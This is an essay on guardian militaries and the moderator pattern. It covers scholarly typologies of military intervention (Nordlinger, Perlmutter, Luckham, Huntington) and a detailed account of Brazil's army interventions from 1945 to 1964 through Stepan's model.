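# Guardian militaries and the moderator pattern: armies that repeatedly take power and hand it back

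## Armies that claim to guard the state, and how scholars classify them

A guardian military is an army whose officers claim a lasting right to judge civilian governments and correct them, by removing them if necessary. The officers say they act for something above party politics, such as the constitution, the crown or the republic's founding principles, and they promise to hand power back. The armies of Brazil, Turkey, Thailand and Pakistan have all acted as guardians for decades. Together they have removed or coerced governments more than twenty times since 1932.

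Guardian armies say they overthrow governments to save the constitutional order, but they break that order by doing so, because constitutions do not usually let generals dismiss governments. They then return power to politicians much like the ones they removed. The Turkish army intervened in 1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997, and Cizre (2008) notes in *Ideology, context and interest* that it always gave control back to civilians after a short time. Its commanders said they had rescued the country from one-party authoritarianism in 1960, disorder in 1971 and 1980, and reactionary Islam in 1997.

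Armies hand back power partly because governing harms them politically. El-Shimy (2016), in *A Model of Praetorian States*, a study of Egypt, argues that officers would rather control a civilian government covertly than suffer the political damage of running the country openly. They accept that damage when a dominant civilian party threatens the arrangement. In Brazil before 1964, many civilians accepted the arrangement too. Politicians and officers agreed that the army could remove a government but could not rule for long, which the American political scientist Alfred Stepan called the moderator pattern.

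### Coups, praetorianism and civilian control

A coup d'état is the illegal removal of a government, by force or the threat of it, by people who hold positions inside the state. That last condition separates a coup from a revolution or an invasion. Many researchers also count failed attempts. *Dictators beware!*, an article in the political science magazine The Loop, defines a coup as an attempt by people within the state apparatus to remove the head of government unconstitutionally. Totals for a single country therefore vary a good deal. In *Praetorian Army in Action*, Esen (2021) counts four successful coups and three failed ones in Turkey in less than sixty years.

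Armies can also decide who governs without seizing power. Taylor, in *Politics and the Russian Army*, defines military intervention as the use or threat of force by soldiers, alone or with civilians, to try to change the executive leadership of the state. This includes coups, intimidation, and threats to stop cooperating with the government. Under this definition, a memorandum (a public ultimatum by which commanders force a government to change course or resign) is an intervention even if no soldier leaves barracks.

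Taylor distinguishes intervention, in which the army itself decides to get involved, from arbitration. In arbitration, several people or groups claim to hold legitimate power at once, and the army has to decide whose orders to obey. His examples are Louis Napoleon's coup in France in December 1851 and the Ecuadorian crisis of February 1997. Civilians started both disputes, and the officers could not stay out of them because even inaction would have helped one of the claimants.

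Guardian militaries tend to blur this distinction. Their officers often describe a coup as settling a dispute that politicians had failed to settle. But even when parliament is deadlocked or rival demonstrators fill the streets, a general can obey the government as long as it alone has the lawful claim to his obedience, and disobeying is his own decision. Taylor also insists on including the ordinary case, in which the army does nothing about who rules. Much of the literature leaves it out, and a theory built only from coups cannot show what was different about the times and places without one.

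Praetorianism is a condition in which soldiers exercise independent political power by using or threatening force. Avcı (2019), in *Askeri Rejimlerin Türü ve Sonlanma Şekilleri*, a Turkish survey of types of military regime and how they end, takes this definition from a 1934 text by Watkins. The word comes from the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguard that the emperor Augustus stationed around Rome, which came to impose its wishes on later emperors and killed some of them. The political scientist Amos Perlmutter attributed the Guard's influence to the combination of its monopoly of force in the capital, the lack of a clear rule of succession, and a Senate with enough prestige to make a ruler legitimate. By forcing its candidate on the Senate, the Guard gained far more power than its weapons alone would have given it. Perlmutter thought modern armies no longer defend and embody a ruler's legitimacy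 as the Guard did, though the Thai army, which acts in the name of the king, looks closer to the Roman case than he allowed.

*Political Order in Changing Societies* (Huntington 1968) applies the word "praetorian" to whole societies. In a praetorian society, no institution has enough authority to settle disputes, so every group presses its claims directly with whatever means it has: "The wealthy bribe; students riot; workers strike; mobs demonstrate; and the military coup." Soldiers stand out only because their means are more effective. On this view, coups result from the lack of authoritative institutions, so reforming only the army would leave their cause in place. Most later writers on armies use the word in its narrower sense, as do the definitions here.

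Civilian control is the opposite condition, in which constitutional civilian authorities have the last word and officers obey them even when they disagree. Soldiers can still voice their views. Taylor follows Timothy Colton, a specialist on Soviet politics, in dividing political issues into defence policy (budgets, doctrine, weapons), societal choice (the economy, schools and other domestic matters) and sovereign power (who rules and who decides who rules). Under civilian control, an army can fight hard for its budget but cannot choose the prime minister.

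Samuel Finer, whose *The Man on Horseback* (1962) founded much of this literature, thought that, given an army's weapons, organisation and discipline, scholars should ask why armies usually stay out of politics rather than why they intervene. Aqil Shah, in *Security, soldiers and the state in Pakistan*, answers with professional belief. Officers who think that obeying a constitutional government is part of their job will pass up an opportunity for a coup, but Pakistan's officers have seen themselves as the ultimate guardians of internal order and external security. Finer's own explanation was how firmly the public is attached to its civilian institutions. Where that attachment is weak, officers have more opportunities to intervene and are more likely to succeed.

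### Nordlinger's moderators, guardians and rulers

The best-known classification of military interventions comes from Eric Nordlinger's *Soldiers in Politics* (1977), a study of coups and military governments in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East after 1945. Nordlinger divides the soldiers who intervene into moderators, guardians and rulers, according to how much governmental power they take and how ambitious their political and economic aims are. Brooker, in *Non-Democratic Regimes*, finds the classification unusually systematic because its types are derived from these two variables. The similar term "arbitrator" comes from Perlmutter.

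Two variables, each with a high and a low end, should yield four types, but Nordlinger omits the army that wants to remake the country while staying out of office. He held that the scope of soldiers' aims determines how much power they take, so officers who want to transform an economy have to run the government. The link is looser when their aims are modest. Armies with much the same modest aims may or may not take office, and Nordlinger separates moderators from guardians on that basis.

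Moderators leave civilians in office but veto particular decisions and settle particular political disputes to preserve the status quo. If the veto fails, they may carry out what Nordlinger calls a displacement coup, replacing the government with one they find more acceptable but not joining it themselves. Parties still compete and ministries still make policy, within limits the commanders set. Nordlinger did not think this position was stable. As officers become more political, or find that their vetoes do not bring the results they want, they may conclude that they must govern directly, and become guardians or rulers.

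Nordlinger's guardians have much the same aim as his moderators, to preserve the existing order, but they take office to achieve it. They do this because they see no civilian group able to maintain that order, or because they expect power to go otherwise to politicians whose aims conflict with theirs. In office, they try to end excessive partisanship, quarrelling and corruption and to make the bureaucracy more efficient. They also try to restart economic growth and reduce inflation, public spending and the balance of payments deficit. They usually stay for two to four years and tend to leave when they believe they have undone the previous government's damage.

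Rulers want to control the whole regime as well as the government, and they set no date for leaving because nobody can say how long it takes to remake a country. They break up rival centres of power, ban all independent political organisations and censor newspapers. Some build mass organisations to reach into economic and social life. Guardians try to correct an economy, while rulers launch large programmes of investment and modernisation. Rulers are the most authoritarian type in the scheme and also the rarest. Nordlinger estimated that they made up roughly 10 percent of all cases of military intervention. If that is right, most soldiers who intervene do so as moderators or guardians, with limited aims.

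Turkey's military interventions fit these categories well. Officers governed in 1960–61 and from 1980 to 1983. The second period falls within the two to four years Nordlinger gives for guardian rule, and the first was shorter. In 1971 and 1997 they forced a government out but left civilians to run the ministries, as his moderators do.

### Other uses of the word "guardian"

Perlmutter published his own scheme in 1974 and expanded it in a 1977 book, which came out the same year as Nordlinger's. He mainly distinguishes arbitrator armies from ruler armies. An arbitrator army accepts the existing social order, is willing to return to barracks once it has settled the dispute, and has no political organisation of its own. A ruler army rejects the existing order, has no confidence in civilian rule, expects to stay in power, and builds a political organisation to help it do so. Perlmutter's arbitrators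 include both Nordlinger's moderators and his guardians, because Perlmutter cared more about whether soldiers intend to leave than about whether they occupy ministries in the meantime.

Perlmutter said more than Nordlinger about why arbitrator armies give up power. Their officers value predictable careers and professional skill, and they fear that a long spell in government will ruin both. They also fear that politicians will dismiss or demote them afterwards and that the public will turn against them. So they set a time limit on their rule and hand power to a civilian government they find acceptable. Between interventions, they act as a pressure group behind the scenes. Perlmutter added, giving Turkey as the example, that many such armies keep watch over the civilian authorities or the constitution after returning to barracks, and so maintain their claim to intervene while civilians govern.

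Robin Luckham, a scholar of the Nigerian military, had already tried to describe such armies over time. Luckham (1971), *A Comparative Typology of Civil-Military Relations*, divides the "guardian state" into four forms, which Cizre sets out in her study of Turkey. In direct guardianship, the army regards itself as the sole custodian of national values. In alternating guardianship, it sees itself the same way but moves in and out of power. A catalytic guardian does not want to rule and installs governments favourable to itself, which is close to Nordlinger's displacement coup. A covert guardian, which has no real counterpart in Nordlinger, stays out of view and supports a political order that suits it, while keeping the capacity to act. An observer who looked only for coups would mistake it for an army under civilian control.

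Luckham also distinguished "praetorian" armies from "guardian" ones, though most later writers have ignored the distinction. He called armies praetorian if their boundaries with civilian politics had broken down, as in Syria, Iraq and Paraguay at the time. He called the armies of Egypt and Pakistan guardians because they had held together better as organisations. The distinction has some force, because a united army can decide collectively to withdraw, while one split into political factions cannot easily promise anything. But it has left scholars using the terms inconsistently. Luckham treats guardians and praetorians as separate types, whereas Nordlinger treats guardians as one type of praetorian. Cizre argues that the Turkish army is a guardian but not praetorian, since it refrains from replacing civilian authority, while Sarigil (2011), in *Civil-Military Relations Beyond Dichotomy*,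 presents the same army as the model of a "popular praetorian" one.

Sarigil objects to Luckham's treatment of society, because schemes that set "civilians" against "the military" group voters, newspapers and universities with the politicians, when in guardian interventions they often side with the military. In 1997, when the Turkish generals pressed a government led by an Islamist party to act against political Islam, bureaucrats, universities, civil society groups and the press were also attacking that government, which resigned in June. In surveys from 2005 to 2008, 66.6 percent of Turkish respondents had a great deal of confidence in the armed forces. Sarigil therefore separates popular praetorians, who intervene with broad public sympathy and leave fairly soon, from predatory ones, who stay longer, repress more and lose public trust. He classes the Brazilian army of the 1970s as predatory.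 An army's popularity in such surveys does not show that the public wanted any particular coup, since people may trust soldiers for reasons unrelated to politics.

The Bangladeshi political scientist Talukder Maniruzzaman classified armies by what provokes them to intervene. His arbitrators respond to a danger that civilians and soldiers alike recognise. His partial arbitrators act without that consensus, to stop the rise of a party that threatens the army's own interests. His guardians defend the founding principles of the state, and before they leave they alter the constitution so that later governments cannot stray from those principles. Officers who leave office commonly keep reserved powers: posts, budgets, legal immunities or vetoes that elected governments cannot change. Watmough (2017), in *Democracy in the shadow of the deep state*, treats the result in Turkey and Thailand as a distinct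 type of regime, a "guardian" political order in which elected officials must contend with domains that unelected state elites control.

### Huntington on reformers and veto coups

The schemes so far mainly describe what soldiers do. Huntington explains when they will do it, based on who already takes part in politics and who is trying to get in.

Huntington argues that where a few landowners, clergy and generals monopolise politics, the army becomes a force for reform. Its officers increasingly come from modest families, study abroad, and learn technical and managerial skills that are rare elsewhere in the country. They grow disgusted with the corrupt and passive ruling class, form secret societies with teachers and civil servants, and eventually overthrow the regime. The leaders of such a "breakthrough" coup are usually middle-ranking officers with a programme of social and economic reform,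 whereas older palace coups only replaced one member of the ruling class with another. Huntington's cases include Syria in 1949, Egypt in 1952, Iraq in 1958 and the Thai coup of 1932, which ended the absolute monarchy. He thought Pakistan in 1958 was somewhat similar, though the generals there differed less in background from the politicians they removed.

Once the middle class has entered politics, the army's role changes. Students, unions, parties and businesses now fight each other directly, and soldiers step in to halt the escalation and get people off the streets. When the urban poor and other lower-class groups begin to vote and organise in large numbers, the army becomes a conservative guardian. Its typical act is the veto coup, which keeps a popular party or movement out of power or removes it. This shift does not require officers to change their views, because they belong to the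 middle class, which used to challenge the groups above it and now fears the lower classes. Brooker observes that Nordlinger's guardians resemble Huntington's soldiers in both of these later stages.

The theory, unlike a list of types, predicts that coups become more conservative as participation in politics widens. It also gives a reason to expect coups to recur. The new voters are still there after an intervention, so the party they support, or one like it, is likely to win again. Huntington thought that forms of praetorian society become shorter-lived as participation widens, with oligarchies lasting centuries and mass praetorian systems usually only a few years. He also argued that guardianship corrupts both soldiers and politicians.

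Brooker concludes that the scheme has not proved widely applicable, because Huntington drew it from Latin America. In much of Africa, no landed oligarchy had ruled after independence. Civilian nationalists had already brought the middle class into politics, and the officers who overthrew them in the 1960s were removing weak middle-class governments that faced no threat from a mass movement. The scheme also treats officers as agents of a class, so it does little to explain coups in defence of the army's own budget or autonomy. The idea of the veto coup still applies despite these objections, because it requires only a popular movement that officers are determined to stop. That movement does not have to be one of the poor, and in Turkey in 1997 it was religious.

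### Problems with sorting armies by type

One army can pass through every type on the list. Nordlinger partly allowed for this when he wrote that moderators may become guardians or rulers, and Cizre judges that the Turkish army has moved between all four of Luckham's forms of guardianship. The clearest example is El-Shimy's case of Egypt, where the army permitted the free election of a civilian president, Mohamed Morsi, and removed him by force about a year later. El-Shimy thinks the army's officers take up the role of moderator, guardian or ruler as the risks and opportunities they face change. He does not believe that the army itself had become a different type between the election and the coup.

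An army may not have a single aim to classify. Esen argues that in the 1960s and 1970s the Turkish military had no clearly defined guardian status and that its officers differed strongly on major political questions. Cizre argues that in 1960, 1971 and 1980 the commanders acted partly to deal with a split between radicals and moderates in their own ranks. Such an intervention is partly directed at other soldiers, so outsiders may learn little from its stated purpose about what the officers wanted from the country.

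Stated purposes are poor evidence of why armies take power. Half of Nordlinger's scheme depends on soldiers' aims, but almost every junta (the committee of officers that governs after a coup) announces that its aims are modest and its stay will be short. Nordlinger did not believe such announcements. He held that officers intervene chiefly to protect the army's corporate interests, such as its budget, its autonomy and its monopoly of arms against rival militias. They do so, he argued, when a civilian government has lost legitimacy through corruption, economic collapse, disorder or illegal acts of its own. They may be sincere in speaking for the nation, because they identify it with the army. Taylor reports that most scholars are sceptical of public-spirited explanations for coups, though he thinks some are true and cites the German generals who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. He also notes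 that few officers leave enough public writing to show how they think.

If declared aims are not enough to classify an army, the natural substitute is its conduct, especially how long it stays in power, which is known only after it leaves. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Military Disengagement from Politics* (2014) dates Pakistan's four military regimes to 1958–1969, 1969–1971, 1977–1988 and 1999–2008, or about eleven, two, eleven and nine years. Only the second, under Yahya Khan, was as short as Nordlinger's guardian regimes usually are, and it ended after defeat in war rather than through the voluntary departure Nordlinger had in mind. An observer could not have used duration to classify any of the four in its first year.

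Classifying regimes by how long they stay in power also makes some findings true by definition. Avcı concludes that guardian regimes hand over power voluntarily, because they come to see withdrawal as the better option, while ruler regimes leave only when a counter-coup, foreign pressure or a loss of legitimacy forces them out. This result would be valuable if researchers could identify the two kinds of regime beforehand, but much of it follows from the definition when willingness to leave is part of what makes a regime a guardian regime.

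A defender of the typology can reply that its types describe episodes, not armies. The Turkish army acted as a moderator in 1971 and as a guardian in 1980, so scholars need not decide which it "is" and can more usefully ask what changed in those nine years. This is close to Sarigil's defence of typologies, that they reduce complexity and help researchers formulate explanations they can test. The reply seems right, and it answers the objection that armies change type. It does less to answer the objections about intentions and hindsight, though observers can partly address these by watching early on whether officers take over the ministries, whether they dissolve the parties or only suspend them, and whether they set an election date and keep to it.

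Treating each intervention as a separate episode requires deciding when it ends, and withdrawal, the army's return of executive office to civilians, seldom marks a clear end. Avcı criticises Maniruzzaman for counting the whole period between one intervention and the next as withdrawal, since armies commonly keep a heavy influence on politics during those years. Claude Welch, an American scholar of civil-military relations, set a stricter standard for what he called long-term withdrawal. He required at least one regular and successful change of executive over at least ten years, together with a clear drop in the army's involvement, either from controlling politics to taking part in it or from taking part to only influencing it. A list of separate episodes also leaves out the army's claim to a right to intervene again, which connects them. Luckham's alternating guardianship captures that claim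 better than any of Nordlinger's three types, although Nordlinger's types are more useful for comparing one coup with another.

The table lists the main interventions in the four countries. It includes ultimatums and a 1961 attempt to block a president's succession in Brazil, which ended in a compromise. It leaves out most failed coups.

| Country | Interventions | What the officers said they were guarding |
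|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1945, 1954, 1955, 1961, 1964 | The constitution, law and order |
| Turkey | 1960, 1971, 1980, 1997 | The secular republic and its territorial unity |
| Thailand | 1932, 1933, 1947, 1951, 1957, 1958, 1971, 1976, 1977, 1991, 2006, 2014 | Chiefly the monarchy, from the late 1950s on |
| Pakistan | 1958, 1969, 1977, 1999 | Internal order and external security |

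## Brazil from 1945 to 1964: five interventions and Stepan's moderator pattern

Brazil's armed forces intervened five times between 1945 and 1964 in disputes over who should be president. They removed Getúlio Vargas twice, as a dictator in 1945 and as an elected president in 1954. In 1955 and 1961, groups of officers tried to stop elected politicians from taking office, and other officers blocked them. In 1964 the army overthrew President João Goulart and then governed the country for twenty-one years. *The Military in Politics* (Stepan, 1971) compared the five episodes, using newspaper editorials, military academy files and interviews with officers and politicians. Stepan wanted to know why officers had left government to others four times but kept power in 1964.

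### The emperor's moderating power

The term "moderating power" comes from the constitution that Brazil's first emperor, Pedro I, imposed in 1824. It created a fourth power alongside the legislature, the executive and the courts, which belonged to the emperor alone and was meant to keep the other three in balance. He could appoint and dismiss ministers, dissolve the Chamber of Deputies, suspend judges and grant pardons, and nobody could hold him to account. The idea came from the Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant, who wanted a neutral king to settle disputes between ministers and parliament without governing himself. Brazil's emperor also headed the executive, so he was a party to many of the disputes he settled. Silva and Cruz call the Brazilian version an anachronistic and idiosyncratic reading of Constant.

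The moderating power gave the empire a lawful way to change a government in a crisis. Pedro II, the second emperor, could dismiss a cabinet, call in the other party and dissolve the Chamber, and the new cabinet would then organise and win the election. This procedure disappeared when the army overthrew him in November 1889. The republic's presidents served fixed terms, and only impeachment could lawfully remove one early.

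Bastos and Rocha (2004), in *Os Militares e a Ordem Constitucional Republicana*, trace the army's political ambitions to its victory over Paraguay in 1870 and to the doctrine of the "soldier-citizen", which held that soldiers were destined to civilise Brazilian society. Its main teacher was an army officer and mathematician also named Benjamin Constant. He wanted the army to destroy the monarchy, proclaim a republic, and then return to barracks and hand government to civilians. The army took five years to hand over power. The first two presidents were marshals, and the first civilian president, Prudente de Morais, took office in 1894 and cut the military budget.

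According to Codato's *Os Militares como Árbitros da Nação (I)*, officers under the republic informally took over the emperor's prerogative. From the 1910s, when the republic was in trouble and the empire's reputation was recovering, some politicians wanted to give the power instead to a stronger president, some to the Supreme Court and others to a revived Council of State. A proposal to restore a fourth power to the constitution failed in 1932–34, partly because supporters of the army preferred a National Security Council.

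Officers had come to think poorly of civilians. Brown University Library's *The Rise of the Military in Politics* quotes a 1915 army magazine that presented soldiers' deaths in a domestic war as a lesson to "the timid and indifferent citizens of Brazil". Junior officers rebelled in 1922 and 1924, and a military revolt brought Vargas to power in 1930. *Armed Forces and Politics in Brazil, 1930-1945* describes how changes in the army's size, structure and ideology during his fifteen years in office made it a crucial political actor.

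### What the constitutions told the army to do

The army's claim also had a basis in constitutional text. Article 14 of the 1891 constitution, drafted by the jurist Rui Barbosa, charged the army and navy with defending the country abroad and maintaining the laws at home. It required them to uphold the constitutional institutions and to obey their superiors "within the limits of the law". An officer could read this phrase as protection against criminal orders, or as permission to judge whether the president was acting lawfully. The second reading was possible because the article did not say who else should decide.

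Moraes, in *O poder constituinte e a força*, argues that the clause never fitted a liberal constitution. In liberal theory, the legislature makes laws, the executive carries them out and the courts apply them, which leaves no separate job of "maintaining" them. He calls the army's version of that job an autocratic graft. Moraes does not think Barbosa meant to license coups, and he notes that an early commentator on the constitution saw no such danger in the article. He also finds it odd that the drafters gave soldiers this job, because in October 1887 the officers of the Military Club had begged the regent, Princess Isabel, not to make them hunt runaway slaves.

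Later constitutions kept the idea. The 1937 charter of Vargas's dictatorship let the president decide when the army should defend the state. The democratic constitution of 1946 put the armed forces under the president's supreme authority, again "within the limits of the law", and required them to guarantee the constitutional powers, law and order. Because "constitutional powers" covers Congress and the courts as well as the president, officers could cite the phrase both when they defended a president and when they removed one. Article 142 of the 1988 constitution has similar wording.

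The clauses gave officers an argument, but they cannot explain when coups happened or which succeeded. The 1946 text was in force during the crises of 1954, 1955, 1961 and 1964, which ended in different ways.

### Stepan's propositions

Stepan looked for the explanation in what politicians and officers expected of each other. His model has six propositions, five of which Bastos and Rocha list:

1. All the main political groups try to win the army's support, so a politicised army is normal.
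2. Officers disagree about politics but want to keep the army reasonably united.
3. In some circumstances, politicians accept that the army may check or overthrow the president. They are most likely to do so when newly mobilised groups, previously excluded from politics, seem to threaten the whole system.
4. When civilian elites approve of a president's removal, conspirators find it much easier to build a winning coalition of officers. When civilians withhold approval, the coalition is hard to form.
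5. Civilians and officers both believe that the army may intervene and hold power briefly, and that it may not run the country for long.
6. They share these beliefs because they went to similar schools and read similar books. Officers also defer to civilians socially and intellectually, which helps civilians to keep the lead.

Parties courted the army, and at least one major candidate in every presidential election from 1945 to 1960 was a senior officer. The National Democratic Union (UDN), the main conservative opposition to Vargas, ran an air force brigadier in 1945 and 1950 and supported a general in 1955. Its opponents ran a general in 1945 and a marshal in 1960. Officers also had their own party politics, and competed in elections for president of the Military Club much as politicians competed for seats in Congress.

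Civilian approval helps a coup succeed by swaying undecided officers. The officers who share a conspirator's politics are too few to carry out a coup alone, so he also needs the undecided, who fear above all that army units will fire on each other. If governors, party leaders and newspapers have turned against the president, an undecided officer can expect most of his colleagues to join the coup, so he joins to keep the army together. If they defend the president, joining would split the army. On this account, civilians influence coups without giving orders, and a president's best protection is his standing with the people whose opinions officers respect.

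Nordlinger's moderators, who veto from outside government, behave like Stepan's army. Stepan's pattern also requires civilians to accept that behaviour, so it describes a political system and not only an army.

In *Os Militares na Política*, the Brazilian edition of his book, Stepan gives two reasons why officers before 1964 stopped at removing the president. They were confident that a crisis would end once civilians chose a new president, and they doubted that soldiers had the ability or the legitimacy to govern. He contrasts Brazil with Nigeria and Indonesia, where coups had no such accepted limits and became bloody conflicts in which the winners murdered the losers.

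In *Civil-Military Relations in Brazil and the Coup of 1945*, Magalhães (2002) separately checked what officers believed by sampling ten issues of the army's leading journal, *A Defesa Nacional*, from 1942 to 1945. He found thirty articles on civilian authority and the army's relation to it. Several called the armed forces the "ultimate arbiter" of political conflict, and many stressed the army's historical role and its claim to the moderating power that had once belonged to the emperor. Yet even writers who thought civilians governed badly still treated them as the legitimate rulers. One complained that the labour minister had achieved nothing in two years and asked Vargas to replace him with a better civilian.

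This evidence closely matches Stepan's fifth proposition and comes from a journal that officers wrote for each other. The sample is small, however, and ten of the thirty articles argued that soldiers should stay out of politics altogether. Seven of those ten appeared in 1942 and 1943, and by 1944–45 the great majority of contributors wanted a significant political role for the army.

### Vargas removed twice, in 1945 and 1954

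By 1945 Vargas had ruled without elections for eight years. Brazilian troops had just fought fascism in Italy, and the liberal opposition, which was about to form the UDN, demanded democracy at home. Vargas called a presidential election for 2 December, but his opponents suspected he would cancel it, as he had the one due in 1938. A popular movement was campaigning for him to stay. In late October he made his brother chief of police in the capital. On 29 October the war minister, General Góes Monteiro, moved troops into position, and Vargas resigned.

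Vargas had little legitimacy because he had no electoral mandate, and the officers were largely united. Góes Monteiro and General Eurico Dutra, who had helped Vargas set up the dictatorship in 1937, both turned against him. The head of the Supreme Court became acting president, and Dutra won the election, which took place on the planned date. Magalhães reports that Vargas had never given the armed forces less than 12 percent of the federal budget, and had twice given them more than 20 percent, so a shortage of money is not an obvious motive for the coup.

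Vargas returned in 1951 as an elected president, and officers soon began pressing him over policy. In February 1954 a group of colonels issued a manifesto complaining about the army's pay and equipment and about a plan to double the minimum wage. Vargas dismissed his labour minister, João Goulart, soon afterwards. Amado describes officers in these years as acting like political notables, who influenced major decisions because they believed they had a mission to modernise a traditional society. That role is more ambitious than the one Stepan gives his moderator, who steps in only during a crisis.

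The crisis came on 5 August, when a gunman attacked Carlos Lacerda, the newspaper editor who led the campaign against Vargas, in Rua Tonelero in Rio de Janeiro. Lacerda survived, but the gunman killed an air force major who was protecting him. Air force investigators traced the plot to the head of the president's personal guard. The UDN, much of the press and air force officers demanded that Vargas resign, followed by admirals and then a group of army generals. Vargas had won the presidency fairly, but with the head of his own guard implicated, few officers would fight for him. He agreed to take a leave of absence, learned that the generals did not intend to let him return, and shot himself on 24 August.

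The vice-president, João Café Filho, took over, and congressional elections went ahead in October. But Vargas's suicide had made him a martyr. Crowds attacked opposition newspapers, and the politicians who had brought him down faced an angry electorate that still gave his political heirs strong support.

### Failed attempts to bar elected successors, in 1955 and 1961

Those heirs won the next presidential election, on 3 October 1955. Juscelino Kubitschek won the presidency with about 36 percent of the vote, and Goulart won the vice-presidency. UDN leaders argued that the winner needed an absolute majority, which the constitution did not require, and some openly called for the army to block Kubitschek. Many navy and air force officers agreed, as did an army faction whose spokesman, a colonel, attacked the result at a general's funeral.

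The war minister, General Henrique Lott, wanted to punish the colonel, but Carlos Luz, who was acting president because Café Filho had fallen ill, refused to allow it. Lott concluded that Luz was preparing to keep Kubitschek from taking office. On 11 November he sent troops into the capital, and Congress removed Luz within hours. When Café Filho tried to resume office later in the month, Congress barred him as well. Kubitschek took office in January 1956. Lott had carried out a coup against an acting president to protect an election, which shows that officers could use the moderating role to defend a result as well as to overturn one.

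Stepan thinks the attempt to keep Kubitschek out failed largely because nobody could lawfully have taken his place. In 1945 and 1954 officers removed the president and the next in line took over. Rejecting an election result would have meant setting up a joint government of civilians and soldiers, which many officers thought illegitimate. General Humberto Castello Branco, who in 1964 became the first president of such a regime, argued against one two weeks before the vote at the Superior War College, the armed forces' staff college and think tank. He doubted that the armed forces had the political ability to solve the nation's problems, and warned that such a regime would come in by force, stay by force and leave by force.

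The second attempt followed the resignation of President Jânio Quadros in August 1961. Goulart, again vice-president, was next in line but was on an official visit to China. The ministers of war, navy and air force said they would not accept him. Lacerda, by now a state governor, supported them, but Congress refused to declare Goulart ineligible and few other politicians wanted a coup. Goulart's brother-in-law Leonel Brizola, governor of Rio Grande do Sul, organised resistance over the radio.

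The commander of the Third Army, based in Brizola's state, then refused to follow the ministers, which raised the prospect of civil war. Both sides backed down. Congress created a parliamentary system, and Goulart took office on 7 September with reduced powers. A referendum in January 1963 restored full presidential powers.

Both failures fit the model, since in each case most politicians defended the successor's right to take office and the army split. Two smaller revolts by air force officers against Kubitschek, in 1956 and 1959, also fit, because they had almost no civilian support and collapsed. The events of 1961 also allow a simpler explanation: the ministers gave way because a large army opposed them. Stepan can answer that its commander chose to oppose them during a popular campaign for Goulart, but a single case is not enough to separate the effect of public opinion from the effect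 of troops. The ministers also partly succeeded, because they obtained a weaker president than the constitution provided for.

According to Cohen's *Democracy from Above* (1987), the army's split in 1961 later became a major deterrent to overthrowing Goulart, because conspirators knew that an attempt without wide support could divide the army again.

### The fall of Goulart in 1964

The economy worsened while Goulart was president. Prices rose by about 50 percent in 1962 and 75 percent in 1963, and income per head fell in 1963. The number of voters had grown from 6.2 million in 1945 to 14.7 million in 1962, and farm workers were forming unions. Stepan argues that demands on the government rose while its ability to meet them fell. Cohen replies that Stepan gives the economy too much weight and does not show how the economic and political crises were connected. Cohen argues that the regime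 collapsed because politics had become polarised and radical.

By early 1964 many civilians wanted the army to act, including the governors of Guanabara, São Paulo and Minas Gerais, business leaders, Catholic groups and most of the large newspapers. Goulart was the lawful president, and the referendum had confirmed his powers only a year earlier, so his opponents had to argue that he was about to break the constitution. He made this easier on 13 March, when he told a mass rally that he would push through reforms that Congress had blocked. A week later Castello Branco, now army chief of staff, sent officers an internal memorandum that became the central document of the conspiracy. It warned that the left might use organised labour to overturn the constitutional order.

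Castello Branco wrote the memorandum to win over hesitant officers, so it is better evidence of which arguments worked on them than of why he wanted to act. Cohen, however, takes it as evidence of the leaders' motives and concludes that they would not have intervened merely to stabilise the economy.

Many hesitant officers made up their minds in the last week of March. Sailors mutinied in Rio, and when the navy minister tried to suppress them, Goulart dismissed him. He then let union leaders with ties to the Communist Party help choose the new minister. Cohen notes that even nationalist officers who had supported the president found this unacceptable. The revolt began on 31 March, when troops marched on Rio from Minas Gerais, and it involved almost no fighting. The commander of the Second Army in São Paulo, a friend of Goulart's, asked him to break with the unions' national command and joined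 the revolt when Goulart refused.

The United States supported the coup, though Stepan thinks both sides of the argument over its role exaggerate. The ambassador, Lincoln Gordon, told the US Senate that the movement was "100 percent" Brazilian, while a popular Brazilian book was titled *The Coup Began in Washington*. Stepan shows that the United States had stopped aid to Goulart's government while helping state governors who opposed him, and that President Johnson congratulated the winners before Goulart had left the country. He doubts that American training explains the officers' fear of revolution. In 1963 only two of the 112 Latin American officers who graduated from the main counterinsurgency school at Fort Bragg were Brazilian, and Brazilian strategists had been writing about revolutionary war since the mid-1950s.

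The president of the Senate declared the presidency vacant while Goulart was still in Brazil, and the speaker of the Chamber became acting president. So far the coup resembled earlier ones, but on 9 April the three commanders-in-chief issued an Institutional Act on their own authority. In it they declared that the revolution did not seek legitimacy from Congress because it legitimised itself. On 10 April they removed forty members of Congress and suspended the political rights of a hundred public figures for ten years, and on 11 April they retired 122 officers. Officers no longer trusted civilians to solve a crisis, and many now believed that they could govern better themselves.

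### Editorials as a measure of civilian opinion

Stepan's model risks being circular. If the only sign of civilian approval is that a coup succeeded, approval will appear to explain every success. He needed evidence of opinion from before the outcome was known, and found it in newspaper editorials. For each crisis, he used them to judge whether the major papers still regarded the president as legitimate and whether they thought the army had the right to act against him. Cohen accepts his finding that coups succeeded only when the military had strong civilian support.

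The Rio daily *Correio da Manhã* provides an example of such evidence. It defended Kubitschek's right to take office in 1955 and Goulart's in 1961. On 31 March and 1 April 1964 it ran front-page editorials against Goulart, headlined "Enough!" and "Out!". Within days it was attacking the new regime's arrests and purges. The paper thus held the view that Stepan attributes to civilians in general, that the army could remove a president but should not rule in his place.

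Editorials record the opinions of owners and editors, and most Brazilians had no say in them. People who could not read also could not vote. This matters less for Stepan's propositions, which are about the civilian elites whom officers respected, because those elites did read and write editorials. But "civilian approval" in his model is not the same as public support. Vargas and Goulart both had large followings among workers whose views hardly appear in the conservative press.

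A greater difficulty is that the newspapers took part in the events. Lacerda edited one while campaigning to bring Vargas down. Krilow and Martins (2023), in *João Goulart e a Grande Imprensa nas Eleições Presidenciais (1955 e 1960)*, study how four of Rio's main dailies portrayed Goulart in his two vice-presidential campaigns, and sum up the portrayal in the subtitle "from subversion to revolution". In 1964 papers presented themselves as defenders of democracy and argued that the government had become illegal. Stepan uses editorials to measure approval for a coup. An editorial demanding a coup shows that its author approved of one, but it may also be an attempt to persuade others to approve.

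### Objections to the model

Stepan's most persistent critic is the Brazilian philosopher João Quartim de Moraes, who calls the army's moderating power a mystification made worse by being presented as science. He points out that the emperor's moderating power was a set of discretionary rights that one constitution gave to one man, and that no constitution passed it to the generals. Describing coups as "moderation" repeats the officers' preferred description. *Civil-Military Relations in Brazil*, a review of the literature, reports a similar criticism, that the moderator reading hides an anti-democratic tradition in the armed forces.

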